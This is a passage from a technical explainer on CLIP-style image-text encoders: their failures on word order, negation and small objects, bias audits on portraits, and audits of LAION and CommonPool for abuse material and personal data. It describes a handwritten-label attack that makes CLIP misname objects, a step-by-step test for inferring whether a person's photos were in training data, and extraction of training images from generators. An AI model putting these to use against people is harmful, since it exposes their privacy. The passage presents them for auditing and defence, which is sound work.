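| FLAVA, separate encoders | 25.3% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| FLAVA, multimodal encoder | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |

CLIP can score below chance without reading the captions backwards. A model fails an example if it gives the same photograph the higher score for both captions, whereas a random guesser sometimes gets both choices right. CLIP's image score was 0% on examples whose two photographs came from the same series, with similar people, backgrounds and lighting. Its text score is only just above chance, given a margin of error of about 4.5 points with 400 examples. FLAVA's multimodal encoder helps but does not bring the group score up to chance.

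Some of the difficulty has little to do with word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. One caption describes a zebra as something that starts with Z and ends with A.

### ARO and training with hard negatives

Winoground is too small to measure separate skills reliably, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 items. Each item has one image and a choice of captions: two in the relation and attribute tasks, and five in the order tasks (the original and four shuffled versions).

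| Task | Example of a wrong caption | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Order, MS-COCO | Shuffled caption | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Order, Flickr30K | Shuffled caption | 20% | 59% | 91% |

FLAVA scored 73% on attributes but 25% on relations, so it usually rated the wrong order higher. It also scored below chance on the order tasks.

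NegCLIP is a CLIP model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned with hard negatives, which are wrong matches that closely resemble the right one. For every caption in a batch, a program made a false version by swapping nouns, adjectives, verbs or phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become a sentence in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks. For each image, the team also added a similar one to the batch. In a batch of *N* images and 2*N* texts, the loss for each image keeps CLIP's form, but its softmax covers all 2*N* texts. The false captions have no matching images, so the text-to-image half of the loss leaves them out. Because each image's softmax includes a reordered version of its own caption, ignoring word order raises the loss.

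The fine-tuning on MS-COCO did not substantially reduce accuracy on five ordinary classification and retrieval tests. *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) applies a related idea to SigLIP, with matched changes to the image and the text. It discards edits that make it unclear which text belongs to which image.

### SugarCrepe and the gains that survived

Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd or ungrammatical, so a program can reject them without the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two text-only models, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar. On nine of ten tasks from earlier benchmarks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Winoground avoids this problem because each of its paired captions is right for one of two images. A model that used only the text would choose the same caption for both images and get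 a text score of zero.

To build a fairer test, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions for MS-COCO images. For an image of a man swinging a tennis racket while a group of people watches, the wrong caption has the group swinging and the man watching. They checked by hand that each wrong caption was wrong. They also compared the plausibility and grammar scores of the right and wrong captions, and dropped items until neither kind of caption had an overall advantage. The text-only models score about 50%, or chance level, on the remaining 7,512 items.

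The next table shows how well NegCLIP's gains persisted across item types. Hsieh and colleagues made the older-style items by applying the earlier benchmarks' methods to the same MS-COCO captions. "Replace" items change one word or phrase, and "swap" items exchange two. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Model | Older style, replace | Older style, swap | SugarCrepe, replace | SugarCrepe, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
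| CLIP as released | 75.7% | 71.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives | 77.1% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| NegCLIP | 85.7% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 75.3% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

On swap items, training with hard negatives added 25.5 points over plain fine-tuning on older-style tests but only 4.5 points on SugarCrepe. On replace items, the gain shrank from 8.7 points to 0.6. NegCLIP scores 12 points higher than the released CLIP on SugarCrepe's swap items, but plain fine-tuning on MS-COCO accounts for more than half of that gain.

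Hsieh and colleagues attribute the lost gains to overfitting. A model trained to reject clumsy sentences can learn to recognise clumsiness instead of comparing the sentence with the picture. The clearest example is a model trained on false captions made by adding "no" or "not". It scored 99.5% on older-style items of that kind, where the negating word is enough to identify the false caption, but did no better than a plainly fine-tuned model on the other older-style replace and swap items. Hard negatives therefore help with word order, but far less than ARO suggested.

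### Negation

A search for "a beach with no people" tends to return beaches with people on them. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) measured this failure with NegBench, which has 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In its multiple-choice task, the model must pick the right description of an image from four, such as "This image includes a dog but not a cat", so chance is 25%. The best of the five small CLIP-type models scored 39% on MS-COCO images, and most were close to chance.

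On another set of photographs, OpenAI's CLIP scored 82% when the right answer only named things in the picture, but 3% when it only said that something was absent. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP gives affirmative and negated captions overlapping embeddings. A picture of a dog therefore matches "This image does not include a dog" more closely than the correct "This image does not include a cat", because the first caption mentions a dog, so CLIP can score far below chance.

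Misreading negation has more serious consequences in medicine, where reports routinely list what a scan does not show. Two medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, scored 15.8 and 33.2 points lower on chest X-ray questions when they had to decide whether one finding was present or absent than when they had to choose between two different findings.

Captions on the web mostly describe what is in a picture, so Alhamoud and colleagues tried to supply captions that mention what is absent. For each of about 10 million images, a language model suggested objects that might appear, an object detector confirmed that they were absent, and the language model wrote new captions saying so. A second dataset contains sets of four captions, one right and three wrong. The table shows CLIP's results on MS-COCO. Retrieval counts as correct if the right image is among the first five results.

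| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with absent objects | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| The same, plus sets of four captions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on captions that mention absent objects raised retrieval with negation by 9.8 points, but training on the original captions alone raised it by 6.5. Training on the sets of four captions gave the best multiple-choice score but worse retrieval. SugarCrepe's findings are a reason to treat that score with caution, because the training data had the same four-way format as the test.

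A user can often avoid negation. "An empty beach" is probably a better query than "a beach with no people", because it describes the picture in positive terms. The user can also search for beaches and then use a separate classifier or detector to filter out images with people.

### Long captions and the first sentence

Another problem with detailed queries is that dual encoders rely heavily on the beginning of a text, as Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*. They took the first two sentences of detailed captions, which averaged 47 tokens and so fit within the models' limits of 64 or 77, and put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. The copies add no information, but they made retrieval worse for all four models, with very large drops for SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Swapping the two original sentences also hurt every model, with SigLIP 2 losing the most,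 at 8.5 points.

Training on longer captions does not solve this by itself. Long-CLIP, an earlier adaptation of CLIP, accepts 248 tokens and was trained on captions several sentences long. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of a caption, Long-CLIP's accuracy at finding the right image fell by 9.7 points. Removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points. In these datasets, the first sentence usually summarises the whole picture, so a model can match image and text well without using the rest. On average, Long-CLIP rated images as slightly more similar to the summary alone (0.320) than to the full caption (0.308).

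Lavoie and colleagues' remedy, DeBias-CLIP, trains on each full caption and on a shortened version. A program makes the shortened version in three steps:

1. Remove the opening summary.
2. Pick a random selection of the remaining sentences, in any order.
3. Insert a random number of empty tokens at the start, so that later positions also receive training.

The method adds no parameters, and training takes three passes through 1.2 million images. The table shows the share of searches in which the first image was correct. All the models in it have the same small image encoder.

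| Model | Urban1k, long captions | MS-COCO, short captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.4% | 32.7% |
| Long-CLIP | 79.5% | 40.4% |
| DeBias-CLIP | 93.0% | 43.0% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the summary. Training Long-CLIP for three passes instead of one raised its Urban1k score to 82.7%, and leaving out the summary raised it to 92.6%. With DeBias-CLIP's training, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered the score of OpenAI's CLIP by only 3.5 points, but it still lowered SigLIP 2's by 6.5 points.

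*CLIP Under the Microscope* reports a similar bias in lists of objects, where CLIP's text encoder gives more weight to the object mentioned first. It therefore makes sense to put the most important part of a query first when using these models.

### Small objects in large pictures

V*-classification, a test from November 2026, measures whether an encoder can identify small details in large pictures. On full images, every encoder in Csákány's comparison scored within 10 points of chance.

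Resizing explains part of this. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shows a scooter 60 pixels wide, shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels wide for the encoder leaves the scooter about 3 pixels wide, much narrower than one 14-pixel patch. At 1,036 pixels, the scooter is about 16 pixels wide, roughly the width of one patch in a grid of 5,476. The encoder then summarises all the patches in one embedding, and its training captions probably never mentioned such a small part of the scene. *CLIP Under the Microscope* also finds that CLIP's image encoder favours larger objects.

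Enlarging part of the picture helps chatbots that read images with small details. *SEE* (2026) reports gains of 2.3 to 13.1 points on small objects from a method that lets the chatbot re-examine enlarged crops. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) show a case in which enlargement alone, without any added detail, corrected the answer. For a dual encoder, a developer can cut each photograph into overlapping tiles and classify them separately. A four-by-four grid needs 16 runs of the image encoder instead of one. It also gives the model 16 chances of a false alarm, so the developer has to reset the confidence threshold on tiled pictures.

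### Written words that override objects

Large, legible words in a picture, by contrast, can influence the model too much. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found that when an object has a handwritten label stuck on it, CLIP may name the word instead of the object. For example, it can identify an apple labeled with the name of an electronic gadget as the gadget. Anyone with a pen and paper can cause this error without access to the model.

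The researchers attributed the effect to "multimodal neurons", units in the image encoder that respond to one concept in several forms. A unit may respond to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of one and the written word "spider". This helps CLIP recognise drawings and read signs, but it also means that the written word counts as evidence that the object is present. Contrastive training probably encourages this, because posters, packaging and book covers on the web often show words that their alt-text repeats. Reading those words is the easiest way to match the image to its text.

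To defend against misleading writing in pictures, developers can remove training pairs whose image displays its own caption, fine-tune the model on pictures with misleading labels, or switch off the parts of the encoder that respond most to writing. Users can run a text detector and cover the words before encoding the picture. All of these can weaken the model's ability to read, which matters when a shop sign or street name is the best clue. A city that uses the model to sort pictures of vehicles has little need for that ability. Its test pictures should include a van with "scooter hire" painted on the side, to check whether the model labels it a scooter.

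### Larger and newer encoders

Larger models and better data have nearly solved some of these tests but hardly changed scores on others. The table gives SugarCrepe scores by type of wrong caption, again with chance at 50%. The first two models have the same architecture and processed about the same number of image-text pairs in training, counting repeats, so the difference in their scores comes mainly from the data.

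| Model | Parameters | Object replaced | Attribute replaced | Relation replaced | Objects swapped | Attributes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L | 428 million | 94.1% | 79.2% | 65.2% | 60.2% | 62.3% |
| DataComp, ViT-L | 428 million | 95.5% | 84.5% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% |
| LAION, ViT-bigG | 2.5 billion | 96.7% | 88.1% | 74.8% | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| People | | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

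The largest model is close to people at detecting a wrong object and has improved at detecting a wrong attribute, but it is no better than much smaller models at detecting swapped objects. The swapped-object category has only 246 items, so differences of a few points between models mean little. However, the model trails people by more than 30 points there, which is far too large a gap to be chance.

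Performance on negation improved even less. Alhamoud and colleagues found no benefit from enlarging the image encoder from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better than CLIP. SigLIP 2 is more sensitive than CLIP to where information appears in a text, although it is more accurate than CLIP when the caption is in its usual order.

The swap and negation scores come from models released between 2021 and early 2025. Developers who need a model to handle word order or negation should run SugarCrepe's swap items and NegBench on the encoder they plan to use, because a higher ImageNet score is weak evidence of progress on either. CLIP's 24.8% on CLEVR's counting task is also old, so they should test counting on their own pictures.

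Generative models are now the stronger candidates for counting and spatial questions. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of a set of visual puzzles that included matching, counting and spatial structure, and 80.6% of a second set designed to differ from the first. Negation may still need a separate check, because *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 generative models did much worse on negated questions than on the originals.

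## Checking what the model does with pictures of people

A user can turn CLIP into a classifier for shop cameras by typing "shoplifter" and "customer" as class names. It will label some customers as shoplifters, although a still picture rarely shows whether someone intends to pay. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI gave this as an example of a task that may be unsuitable for AI. Users invent such classes after a model is released, so its developer cannot test them all beforehand. The OpenAI team called the choice and wording of categories "class design" and identified it as a source of bias alongside the training data.

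### Demeaning labels on portraits

The team tested this with FairFace, a set of portraits chosen to balance age, gender and race. Zero-shot CLIP identified gender correctly for more than 95% of the faces in each of the seven race categories. The team then had CLIP sort 10,000 of the faces into 21 classes. Fourteen combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

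CLIP put 4.9% of the FairFace images in a non-human class. It put 16.5% of the images labeled male in a crime-related class, compared with 9.8% of those labeled female. The table breaks the results down by the dataset's race labels.

| Race label | Put in a non-human class | Put in a crime-related class |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
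| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP assigned the non-human labels most often to Black people, repeating an old racist insult. The crime column is harder to interpret. White faces have the highest rate, possibly because the neutral labels for White people matched their faces poorly. When CLIP had to name a person's race, it was right for only 58.3% of White faces, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white. CLIP can choose a demeaning label because that label matches the face well or because the neutral labels match it badly, and the percentages do not distinguish between the two.

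### The missing class "child"

People under 20 were the most likely to receive a demeaning label, either crime-related or non-human. The team added a "child" class and ran the test again. The table shows the share of images that received a demeaning label.

| Age | Original classes | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
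| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding a one-word class for children, which the original list lacked, removed almost nine-tenths of the demeaning labels given to young children without any change to the model. Adults already had a suitable class, so their rates fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the demeaning labels that remained must have some other cause. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's separate account of these tests, concludes that people judging whether one model is "better" than another should consider its possible effects in use.

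An operator who uses a fixed list of labels can leave out "criminal" and "gorilla". A search box removes that control, because anyone can type "criminal" and the model will rank the people in the archive by how well their pictures match the word.

### Occupations and thresholds

The confidence threshold is another design choice that affects which biases appear. OpenAI's team had CLIP label official portraits of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split across 300 labels would give each 0.33%, so the lower threshold admits labels that score only slightly above that. A product that shows ten tags per picture could easily include such labels.

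The team also tested CLIP with the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image services had returned for the same portraits. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

### Surveillance and celebrity names

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras. CLIP first had to choose the caption that matched the main content of each scene, such as an empty car park, from at least six options, and it was right 91.8% of the time. The team then added a caption that was almost right, such as one that called a white car red. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption for 40.7% of the images, which accounts for the whole drop. CLIP's results were close to chance when it had to detect whether a small feature was present, such as a person standing in a corner.

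CLIP can name some famous people from photographs, although nobody trained it to recognise faces. It learned the names from text beside pictures on the web. On about 8,000 photographs of celebrities, the best model picked the right name from 100 options 59.2% of the time, and from 2,000 options 42.2% of the time, where guessing would give 0.05%. The photographs show mostly lighter-skinned people, so the scores may not hold for people with darker skin.

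The team argued that CLIP adds little to common kinds of surveillance. Face recognition already had large labelled datasets and more accurate dedicated systems, and CLIP cannot by itself locate or outline objects. It could matter more for niche uses that nobody has built a dataset for, because using it requires no training data and much less skill. The argument about common surveillance depends partly on the accuracy of a 2021 model. The argument about niche uses becomes stronger as encoders improve, and the team expected later models to learn a person's name from fewer pictures.

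### Inferring who was in the training data

If a model can match a face to a name, it probably saw the two together in training. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, turned this into a test that needs only the ability to query the model:

1. Collect up to 30 photographs of a person whose name is known.
2. Put the name and 999 others into 21 templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name.
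3. For each template, let the model pick a name for every photograph, and keep the name it picks most often.
4. If the real name wins with at least one template, conclude that the training data included the person.

The researchers tried this on models trained on LAION-400M, using actors with fewer than 300 captioned pictures among the 400 million. The test detected more than 69% of the actors who were in the data and wrongly flagged nobody. However, only eight of the 152 actors were absent from the data, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 30%.

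Hintersdorf and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They added pictures of 100 celebrities to a dataset of 2.8 million pairs, left out another 100, and trained models on it. With 75 pictures per person, the test found over 95% of the celebrities included and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of those left out. With ten pictures per person it found about two in three of those included, and with a single picture it still found 24.9% for one model.

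A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on a person's pictures, but a negative result does little to rule it out, especially for a private person with few captioned photographs online. People can use the test to check whether a company trained on their pictures, and strangers can use it to check the same thing without their involvement.

### More data and more bias

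Researchers disagree about whether larger datasets make models more biased, partly because they measure different things. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) reused OpenAI's crime-related and non-human labels to test 14 models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B. The only acceptable class was "human being". The pictures showed 597 people who had stated their own race and gender, and who all wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression.

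Moving to the larger dataset lowered the probability of "criminal" by 33% on average for the smaller encoders but raised it by 37.5% for the largest. The largest encoder gave the label to 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latin faces, 61% of White faces and 28% of Asian faces. An earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reported that the share of Black women labelled criminal rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

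These rates are several times higher than OpenAI's, probably in large part because of the class list. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the only harmless option was a weak match. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a synonym for "human being", another template or another model could reverse the result. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to what other lists would produce. The large differences between groups on the same list are more informative, though OpenAI's probe ranked the groups differently.

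Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared the same two datasets with two measures. The harm rate is the share of all pictures that receive a harmful label. For two groups with rates of *p*(high) and *p*(low), the skew is

skew = *p*(high)/*p*(low) − 1

so rates of 12% and 8% give a skew of 0.5. With the large encoder, the average skew between races for crime labels rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace and from 2.18 to 4.64 on a second set of pictures. The harm rate hardly moved, staying at 3% on FairFace and going from 8% to 7% on the other. In this test, more data made the labels less evenly distributed without making them more common.

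The content of the captions seems to matter more than their number. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used detectors and classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in that dataset. In images whose captions include crime-related words, men were 57% more common than in the dataset as a whole, people perceived as Black were 51% more common, and people perceived as Middle Eastern were 206% more common.

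They then took words for social roles, such as "sailor", and checked whether the words that appear more often with women in the data also lie closer to pictures of women in a trained CLIP model. A linear fit across these words explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's gender bias, depending on the test pictures. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white.

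If the bias comes from proportions in the data, a larger sample of the same web should leave it unchanged, and one experiment found little change. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) trained SigLIP models on 100 billion pairs and on random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. The models labelled random ImageNet pictures "Male" rather than "Female" about 85% of the time at every dataset size. Stereotypes about occupations did not weaken with more data either. LAION-2B is larger than LAION-400M but also used a looser similarity threshold, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of size.

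Larger training datasets may still produce subtler associations. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* tested 43 CLIP models and found human-like impressions of traits that a face cannot reveal, such as trustworthiness, only in those trained on the largest dataset.

### Results for newer models

Google trained SigLIP 2 on data adjusted to reduce bias. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the bias towards one gender label fell from 35.5 to 7.3 in a large version of the model, and from 35.6 to 19.4 in a smaller one. These figures are probably percentage points from an even split, since 35 points would match the 85% above. SigLIP 2 also beat its predecessor on most benchmarks, so the adjustment did not obviously hurt performance, although Google changed much else at the same time.

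A model can score better on this measure and still be biased. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audited SigLIP 2 and three other multilingual models in ten languages and found that training in many languages did not reduce race and gender bias.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the widest comparison so far, covering 194 models, including SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2. In one test, models judge whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and each model's score is its accuracy on whichever of four groups it is least accurate on, usually blond men. Models trained on more data, and on carefully filtered data, did better. Enlarging the encoder with everything else fixed did not help, and lowered worst-group accuracy in 16 of 26 comparisons.

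Filtering looks much worse in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), which measured how closely 131 CLIP models associate different social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures. The training data predicted these associations far better than the architecture did, and models trained on datasets selected by a filtering network tended to have especially strong ones. However, Sarridis and colleagues found the highest worst-group accuracy, 86.2%, in models trained on DFN-5B, which was also selected by a filtering network.

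Both results can be true. A model that learns more from its data recognises a visible trait such as hair colour more reliably in everyone, but it can also reproduce the data's attitudes towards groups. The first result matters more for classifying visible things, and the second for open-ended search. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that bias in the embeddings carries over into image-search results, though it does not fully establish causation.

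### Debiasing methods and their costs

Methods that leave the trained encoders alone are the cheapest to try. Bias Prompts works on the text embeddings. It finds the directions that distinguish phrases such as "male" and "female" and removes them from every class embedding. For a single direction **a** of length 1, the corrected embedding is

**u**′ = **u** − (**a** · **u**)**a**

The full method adds a calibration step that brings the embeddings of pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together. This correction removes information that a user searching for "a woman on a bicycle" needs. SANER avoids this problem by changing only texts that mention no gender or other protected attribute. Prompt Array places learned tokens before sensitive queries and trains them so that a second network cannot predict a person's group from the similarity scores.

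Al Sahili and colleagues tested all three. The table shows their results for crime labels on FairFace, with models trained on 400 million pairs.

| Model | Method | Gender skew | Race skew | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, small | None | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| | Bias Prompts | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large | None | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| | Bias Prompts | 1.09 | 0.98 | 30% |
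| LAION-400M, small | None | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| | Bias Prompts | 0.47 | 1.75 | 14% |
| | Prompt Array | 0.71 | 1.51 | 6% |
| | SANER | 0.21 | 1.49 | 10% |

No method improved all three measures. With the small OpenAI model, Bias Prompts nearly eliminated the gender skew, but mostly by giving more people a crime label. In a set with equal numbers of men and women, the figures imply rates of roughly 5% for one gender and 11% for the other before the correction, and 27% and 30% after it. Reporting only the skew would hide this increase. The comparison also leaves out accuracy on ordinary tasks, so a developer has to measure any loss there separately.

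Changing the training data seems more likely to preserve task performance. *FairDeDup* (2024) modifies a method that removes near-duplicate training images, and reports fairer results than the original method in nearly all cases while maintaining task performance. This requires training a new model, which few users can afford. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) instead looks for units in the image encoder that respond to apparent gender, age or race.

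Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on CommonPool, with faces blurred, still guessed gender and race well above chance. The models classified at most 0.1% of any group as non-human, but they labelled 17% to 21% of Black, East Asian and Southeast Asian men as female.

### An audit for one deployment

The street photographs that the city sorts by vehicle also show riders and pedestrians, even though the city does not need to classify people. An audit for this use could run as follows.

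1. **Write down the decision that each label leads to.** Remove any class that a picture cannot show, such as "shoplifter" or "suspicious person". Some biometric uses are unlawful however well they work.
2. **Give everyone in the pictures a fitting class.** For the city, this means adding "pedestrian", "child" and "wheelchair user" to the vehicles, so that a wheelchair does not become a scooter. Staff should not be able to add classes without a new test.
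3. **Record who is in the test pictures.** Ideally, volunteers describe themselves. Two annotators in the study by Girrbach and colleagues agreed only moderately on perceived race (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), so an audit that relies on annotators should report how often they disagree.
4. **Include enough people in each group.** If none of *n* people receives a harmful label, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 different people per group.
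5. **Report accuracy, harm rate and skew for each group.** A low skew can hide a high harm rate, and an average can hide one badly served group.
6. **Repeat the test with other wordings, templates and thresholds.** If a synonym changes which group fares worst, the result is too fragile to rely on.
7. **Test free-text search separately, if the system offers it.** Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, provide 374 words in ten categories of bias. The auditor can enter them and record who appears among the first results. Searches for the names of consenting staff show whether the system can find individuals.
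8. **Measure everything again after any debiasing.** This includes vehicle accuracy, and it has to use the exact model that the city will run.

Before the first test, the city should decide which results would stop the project. It should run the audit again whenever it repeats its accuracy test or changes the classes.

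## Auditing the web data for illegal, private, copyrighted and planted material

Testing a model's answers rarely reveals whether its training data included a scanned passport or an illegal photograph. An auditor has to examine the image-text pairs to find out, and how much they can examine depends on what the developer published.

### What an auditor can see

LAION and the DataComp team published tables of links instead of pictures. Each row of CommonPool holds an image's web address, the text found with it, and details such as the image's size and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. An auditor can search the texts and sort the addresses by website without downloading any images, but has to fetch the images from the original sites to examine them. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded part of CommonPool in April 2025 for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, and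 21.4% of the links failed, about a fifth of those because the site refused access. The missing images may well include more private material than the rest, because people take down pictures they regret publishing.

Many countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, even for research. Auditors there cannot lawfully download such images, so they compare image hashes with lists kept by authorised organisations.

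With the private corpora behind CLIP, ALIGN and Florence, an auditor can do much less.

| Question | Corpus published as links | Corpus not published |
|---|---|---|
| Does a certain text or website occur? | Search the table | Ask the developer |
| Does it include known illegal images? | Compare hashes or addresses with official lists | Only the developer can compare |
| Does it include a particular person? | Search for the name, then check the pictures | Query the model, if it is available |
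| How much personal information does it hold? | Estimate from a random sample | No independent estimate |

The query in the third row is the face-and-name test by Hintersdorf and colleagues, which cannot show which website the pictures came from.

### From the first LAION audit to Re-LAION-5B

LAION released LAION-400M in August 2021. By October, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had reported in *Multimodal datasets* that it contained images and texts depicting rape, pornography, malign stereotypes, and racist and ethnic slurs. LAION's similarity filter does not screen out such material, because a pornographic picture with an accurate caption matches well.

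*Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit, reports that researchers had previously examined such datasets by analysing the images, looking at the websites they came from, or searching for texts that did not fit their image. It also notes that nearly 30% of the English pairs in LAION-2B, about 700 million, are duplicates. Removing one link to a harmful picture can therefore leave other copies in the dataset.

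In March 2022 LAION released LAION-5B, nearly 15 times the size of LAION-400M. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. Investigators search for such material mainly by comparing image hashes with those of abuse images that child-protection organisations have already identified, so they do not need to look at the pictures. The Observatory counted 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

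The suspected instances amount to about one pair in 1.8 million. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would have less than a 1% chance of containing one, so auditors have to search for this material specifically. The count is a minimum, because hash matching misses uncatalogued images and auditors can't check images that have gone offline.

LAION withdrew both LAION-5B and LAION-400M that month, citing a policy of zero tolerance for illegal content. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a version without the links to the detected material. This version could still contain links to material that the searches missed. CommonPool needs the same screening because it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, as its curators acknowledge.

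### Models trained before the withdrawal

Taking a dataset offline does not affect copies people have already downloaded or models they have already trained. The image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were trained on LAION's data, as were many OpenCLIP encoders. Researchers were still using encoders trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B in 2025, when Al Sahili and colleagues compared the encoders' biases. The influence of a few thousand images is spread across all of a model's weights, so the only dependable way to remove it is to retrain the model without them.

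Hong and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals. Others later recovered training images from Stable Diffusion without the captions, by fine-tuning it. These attacks do not apply directly to a dual encoder, because it has no component that produces images, but its outputs can still reveal that its training data included a person's face together with their name.

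### Personal information in CommonPool

CommonPool's curators warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and they blurred faces by default. To check how well this protected people, Hong and colleagues downloaded CommonPool's smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the whole. Each confirmed find in the sample therefore represents about 1,000 in the full corpus.

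The number of finds determines how precise such an estimate is. If an audit of this size confirmed 200 examples of something, the estimate for the full corpus would be 200,000, with a 95% margin of error of about

1,000 × 1.96 × √200 ≈ 28,000

If it found none, the full corpus could still contain up to about 3,000.

The team used a text-recognition program to read any writing in the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal information, on that writing and the captions. The table shows some of the items Presidio flagged in the sample.

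| Type of information | In captions | In writing inside images |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Email addresses | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical information | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| Government identity numbers | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial account numbers | 1,800 | 1,200 |

These figures include many false alarms, such as random digits that resemble an account number, so the researchers inspected flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, including documents belonging to children. They estimate that the full corpus contains at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people who also have a public presence online. Hidden data in some image files gave a full name or the exact place where the picture was taken.

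The blurring missed faces in an estimated 100 million images or more, about 0.8% of the corpus's 12.8 billion pairs. The face detector had missed only 9.5% of faces in the curators' own test, but at this scale that rate leaves a very large number visible. Users can also turn the blurring off, and the published table makes faces easier to extract because it lists the position of every detected face.

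The researchers also found 142 pairs in the sample that linked a full name to a religion, a race or ethnicity, or a sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and the default blurring would have missed 20 of them. One picture came from a news article about a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the newspaper the photograph for that article, which is not the same as agreeing to its use in a training set.

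The audit probably understates the problem because it covered only English text, relied on tools that miss unusual wording, and could not examine pictures that had gone offline.

### Kneschke v. LAION

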